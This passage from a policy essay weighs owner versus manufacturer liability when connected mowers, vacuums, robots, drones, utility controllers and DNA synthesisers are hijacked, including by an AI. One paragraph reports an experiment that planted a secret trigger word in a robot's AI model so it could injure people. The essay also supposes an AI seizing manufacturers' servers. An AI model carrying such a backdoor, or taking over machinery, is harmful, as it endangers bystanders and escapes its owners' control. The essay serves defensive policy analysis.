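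The mowers all had the same administrator password. An owner who changed it would have met the first of the four duties proposed for households, but installing the next update, as the second duty requires, restored the old password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026), an advisory from Spain's cybersecurity agency, adds that users could not switch off the mower's hidden remote access in its settings, and that a factory reset did not remove it. Yarbo at first defended the remote access as intentional and later promised to fix at least part of the problem.

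Other manufacturers have had similar failures. In February, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that DJI's servers had treated an engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries. He had wanted to steer his own vacuum with a game controller. In September, Olivier (2026), in *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*, reported 14 flaws in the services of another mower company, Mammotion. Some let attackers control mowers remotely, and about 337,000 customers' accounts were exposed.

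A flaw in Shark's vacuums let the controls of one machine send commands to others in the same region. The researcher who found it saw more than 1.5 million of the company's serial numbers in one region within a day, but took control of only his own two vacuums. Shark fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026, so owners had nothing to install, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

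In all these cases the manufacturer could have prevented the hijacking, and the owner could do little except unplug the machine. If a hijacked mower injured a neighbour's child today, the parents could sue the manufacturer under product liability law, or the owner for negligence. The owner's home insurance might pay. EU law requires insurance for motor vehicles but exempts those as slow as a robot mower.

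### Robots at work

Businesses and public bodies have more control over their robots, but they still depend on suppliers to fix flaws. In September 2025 Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in four models from the Chinese company Unitree, two robot dogs and two humanoids. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take over a robot completely, and an infected robot could infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the researchers told Unitree about the flaw in May, but the company stopped answering them in July. Nine days after they published, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

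Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models. Makris tried to warn them too and says they ignored him. Under a rule based on warnings, the police's time to act should have started with his message. But an organisation might understandably not believe such a message from a stranger, so a warning should count only if it comes from an official body or the manufacturer.

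A second flaw, in Unitree's G1 humanoid, shows that "install the update" is not always a clear instruction. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported in August that nobody had verified a fixed version. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree had already blocked part of the attack with a change to its servers in July, and it released new software on 1 September. That software reportedly works, but the researcher who found the flaw had not checked it, though he praised Unitree's response this time.

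How many other robots an infected robot can reach depends largely on where its owner keeps it. A single humanoid in a laboratory has no others to infect, but twenty in a warehouse could infect one another within minutes, if the attack works as well there as it did between two robots in one room. A warehouse company can switch off Bluetooth where the robots allow it and put them on a separate network. A security specialist quoted by IEEE Spectrum recommends both, but adds that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

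Many known flaws in robots have no recorded fix. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database that a group of security researchers launched in December 2026. Of its 255 records of flaws in robots, 167 describe attacks that work over a network without a login or any mistake by the user. The group found evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255, or about half, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Some of the others may have fixes that nobody recorded. Even so, owners with a duty to install updates will often have no update available. For example, the Spanish agency reported no fix for flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use, even though anyone on its internal Wi-Fi could steer it without a password.

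An attacker can also tamper with the AI model that controls a robot. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes an experiment in which computer scientists planted a secret code word in such a model. Hearing the word could make the robot injure people. The owner cannot find a hidden trigger by looking at the robot's passwords or updates. The company that supplied the model is much better placed to check where it came from.

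If a hijacked workplace robot injures a worker, the employer's existing insurance would often pay, but an injured visitor would have to sue. It would be reasonable to hold the employer liable if it ignored an official warning or left its robots on an open network, and to hold the manufacturer liable otherwise.

### Drones

Drones are easier to trace to an owner because many countries keep a register. In the EU, operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it carries a camera and is not a toy. EU law requires insurance only for drones of 20 kilograms or more, but some countries go further, such as Germany, which requires it for all drones.

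German aviation law already has a hijacking rule for injuries that drones and other aircraft cause on the ground. The rule is nearly the same as the one for cars, so victims get nothing if the keeper was careful and the hijacker has no money.

An attacker can sometimes control a drone without breaking into it. In June 2012 a team from the University of Texas sent false satellite navigation signals to a small helicopter drone in New Mexico. The drone responded as if it had risen, and descended until a safety pilot took over. Civilian satellite signals were not authenticated, so the owner could have done little except fit a better receiver or keep a pilot ready. A drone controlled this way is as dangerous to people below as one that has been broken into, so lawmakers should decide whether deceiving a machine's sensors counts as taking it over.

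Registration would help a victim find the operator only if the drone could still be identified after the crash. Most small drones cannot do catastrophic harm individually, and a fleet of hundreds usually belongs to a company. The company can afford insurance, train a pilot to take over and limit how far each drone can fly, so owner liability would suit these fleets much better than hobbyists.

### Water systems, dams and power plants

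Industrial controllers are small computers that operate pumps, valves and switches. The case for owner liability is stronger for them than for vehicles, robots or drones, because the owner usually decides whether anyone can reach them from the internet.

In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller that regulated water pressure at a pumping station run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water remained safe. The hackers broke into at least 75 controllers of the same Israeli brand, Unitronics, including at least 34 in American water systems. The controllers were exposed to the internet, and many had the factory password or none. A similar attack in the west of Ireland the following month left about 180 homes without water for two days.

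The utilities could have changed the password and taken the controllers off the public internet at almost no cost. Unitronics could also have forced customers to choose a new password, as it did in software released shortly afterwards. The accounting firm made the same mistake as the utilities, but a water company has a much better reason to know that its equipment is dangerous.

In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, releasing about 500 extra litres of water a second for four hours. The river could carry far more, so there was no flood. The hackers reportedly got in through a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach online. Norway's security service later attributed the attack to pro-Russian hackers. A similar attack on a dam above a town could have endangered people, and preventing it would have taken no more effort.

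The attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025 was more ambitious. According to the Polish cyber response team CERT Polska, it hit more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. The attackers damaged controllers at the farms, and grid operators lost contact with the sites, but the farms kept producing electricity and the heating stayed on. Investigators found factory passwords on some equipment and remote logins without two-factor authentication. Each farm was small enough to seem unimportant, yet an attacker who could disconnect many at once might threaten the whole grid. Owners therefore need an incentive to consider the risk to the grid as well as their own lost sales.

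### Small and large utilities

Since 2018, American law has required water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their systems, including their computers, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. Most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small to be covered. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check utilities' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the policy after several states and water associations challenged it in court. The agency said in 2024 that more than 70 per cent of the utilities it had recently inspected were violating basic requirements of the 2018 law, and that some had not changed factory passwords.

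Fixed costs are as hard on small utilities as on small firms. If a monitoring service costs $50,000 a year, that is $50 per household for a utility serving 1,000 households and 10 cents for one serving 500,000, so it would be unfair to expect the same monitoring from both. But even the smallest utility can change a password and disconnect a controller from the internet, so every utility should have to do both.

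Another drawback of making a public utility pay damages is that it has no shareholders, so the money comes from its customers or local taxpayers, who may be the people it harmed. If a town's water makes 200 residents ill and a court awards them $5 million, the town's 1,000 households would have to pay $5,000 each, while the manager who left the password unchanged may pay nothing. Some states also limit what victims can claim from public bodies. In Pennsylvania, the limit for a local authority, such as Aliquippa's, is $500,000 per incident. Buterin's rule would have little effect there unless the legislature changed the limit.

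A private electricity company with shareholders is a better target for liability. Its regulator can stop it from adding the damages to customers' bills, so the threat of a lawsuit affects the shareholders, who choose its managers. For small public utilities, a free scan of their internet connections and a deadline for fixing whatever it finds would probably achieve more than liability would. EU countries already regulate many larger operators under NIS2.

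### Laboratories that make DNA

There seems to be no documented case of an intruder using a hijacked laboratory to make something dangerous, but laboratory equipment does have security flaws. In April 2023 American agencies warned that an intruder could take control of some of Illumina's DNA sequencing machines over a network and change their settings or results. These machines read DNA but do not make it. The agencies knew of no attacks. Illumina released a fix, but each laboratory had to install it.

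Existing security duties for laboratories depend on the pathogens and toxins they keep. In the United States, laboratories that keep listed pathogens or toxins must register with the government and have a security plan that covers the computer systems controlling access to the registered rooms. These rules do not cover a laboratory that has a DNA synthesiser but no listed pathogens or toxins.

The main rules on synthetic DNA concern who can buy it. A 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA and synthesisers only from suppliers that check their customers and screen for dangerous sequences. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. Checking customers does not help against an intruder who hijacks a legitimate laboratory's machine, but screening sequences does, provided the intruder cannot turn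 it off.

A laboratory can protect itself by keeping the synthesiser off the internet, requiring a member of staff to approve each order at the machine, and keeping a record that the operator cannot change. Ordinary supervision of the room is also a real obstacle, because an AI would need somebody to supply chemicals and handle what the machine produces. The owner is therefore more clearly the least-cost avoider than for almost any other equipment discussed here.

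An epidemic could kill millions of people, and no university could pay the damages. Many commercial insurance policies have excluded communicable diseases since Covid-19. It would also be hard to prove which laboratory an epidemic came from. Licences, inspections and compulsory insurance would therefore do more than lawsuits to prevent one. Strict liability would give insurers a financial reason to care whether these measures work.

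### Where owner liability fits best

The table ranks the classes from best to worst fit for owner liability. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above, and "severity" means the worst harm a plausible hijacking could cause.

| Equipment | Severity | Owner's control over security | Owner's ability to pay | Suitable rule for owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large utilities and power companies | Very high | High | High | Liability, with regular inspections |
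| Laboratories that make DNA | Highest | High | Low compared with the harm | Strict liability, with licences and compulsory insurance |
| Fleets of self-driving vehicles or drones | High | Medium | High, through insurance | Insurer pays first, then recovers from whoever was at fault |
| Small public utilities | High, but local | High for basic precautions | Low | Basic duties, with free scans and deadlines |
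| Workplace robots | Medium | Medium | Medium | Liability for open networks and ignored official warnings |
| Private cars | High if thousands are hijacked | Low | High, through insurance | Recovery only for safety-critical updates they skipped |
| Hobbyists' drones | Low | Low | Low | Registration, with insurance for heavier drones |
| Household robots | Low for each machine | Very low | Low | Disconnecting the robot after a warning |

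Owner liability fits best where a company can pay damages, has connected dangerous machinery to the internet, and could have kept intruders out. Large utilities come first because they meet all of these conditions, and laboratories come second only because they cannot pay the damages.

Private cars and household robots rank near the bottom, even though people own hundreds of millions of them. Buterin wanted the rule to reach as many owners as possible, but the number of owners matters less here because an AI would first have to take over the manufacturers' servers. Buterin's wording already covers the manufacturers as owners of those servers, and a few dozen of these companies could shut an AI out of most of the world's connected cars.
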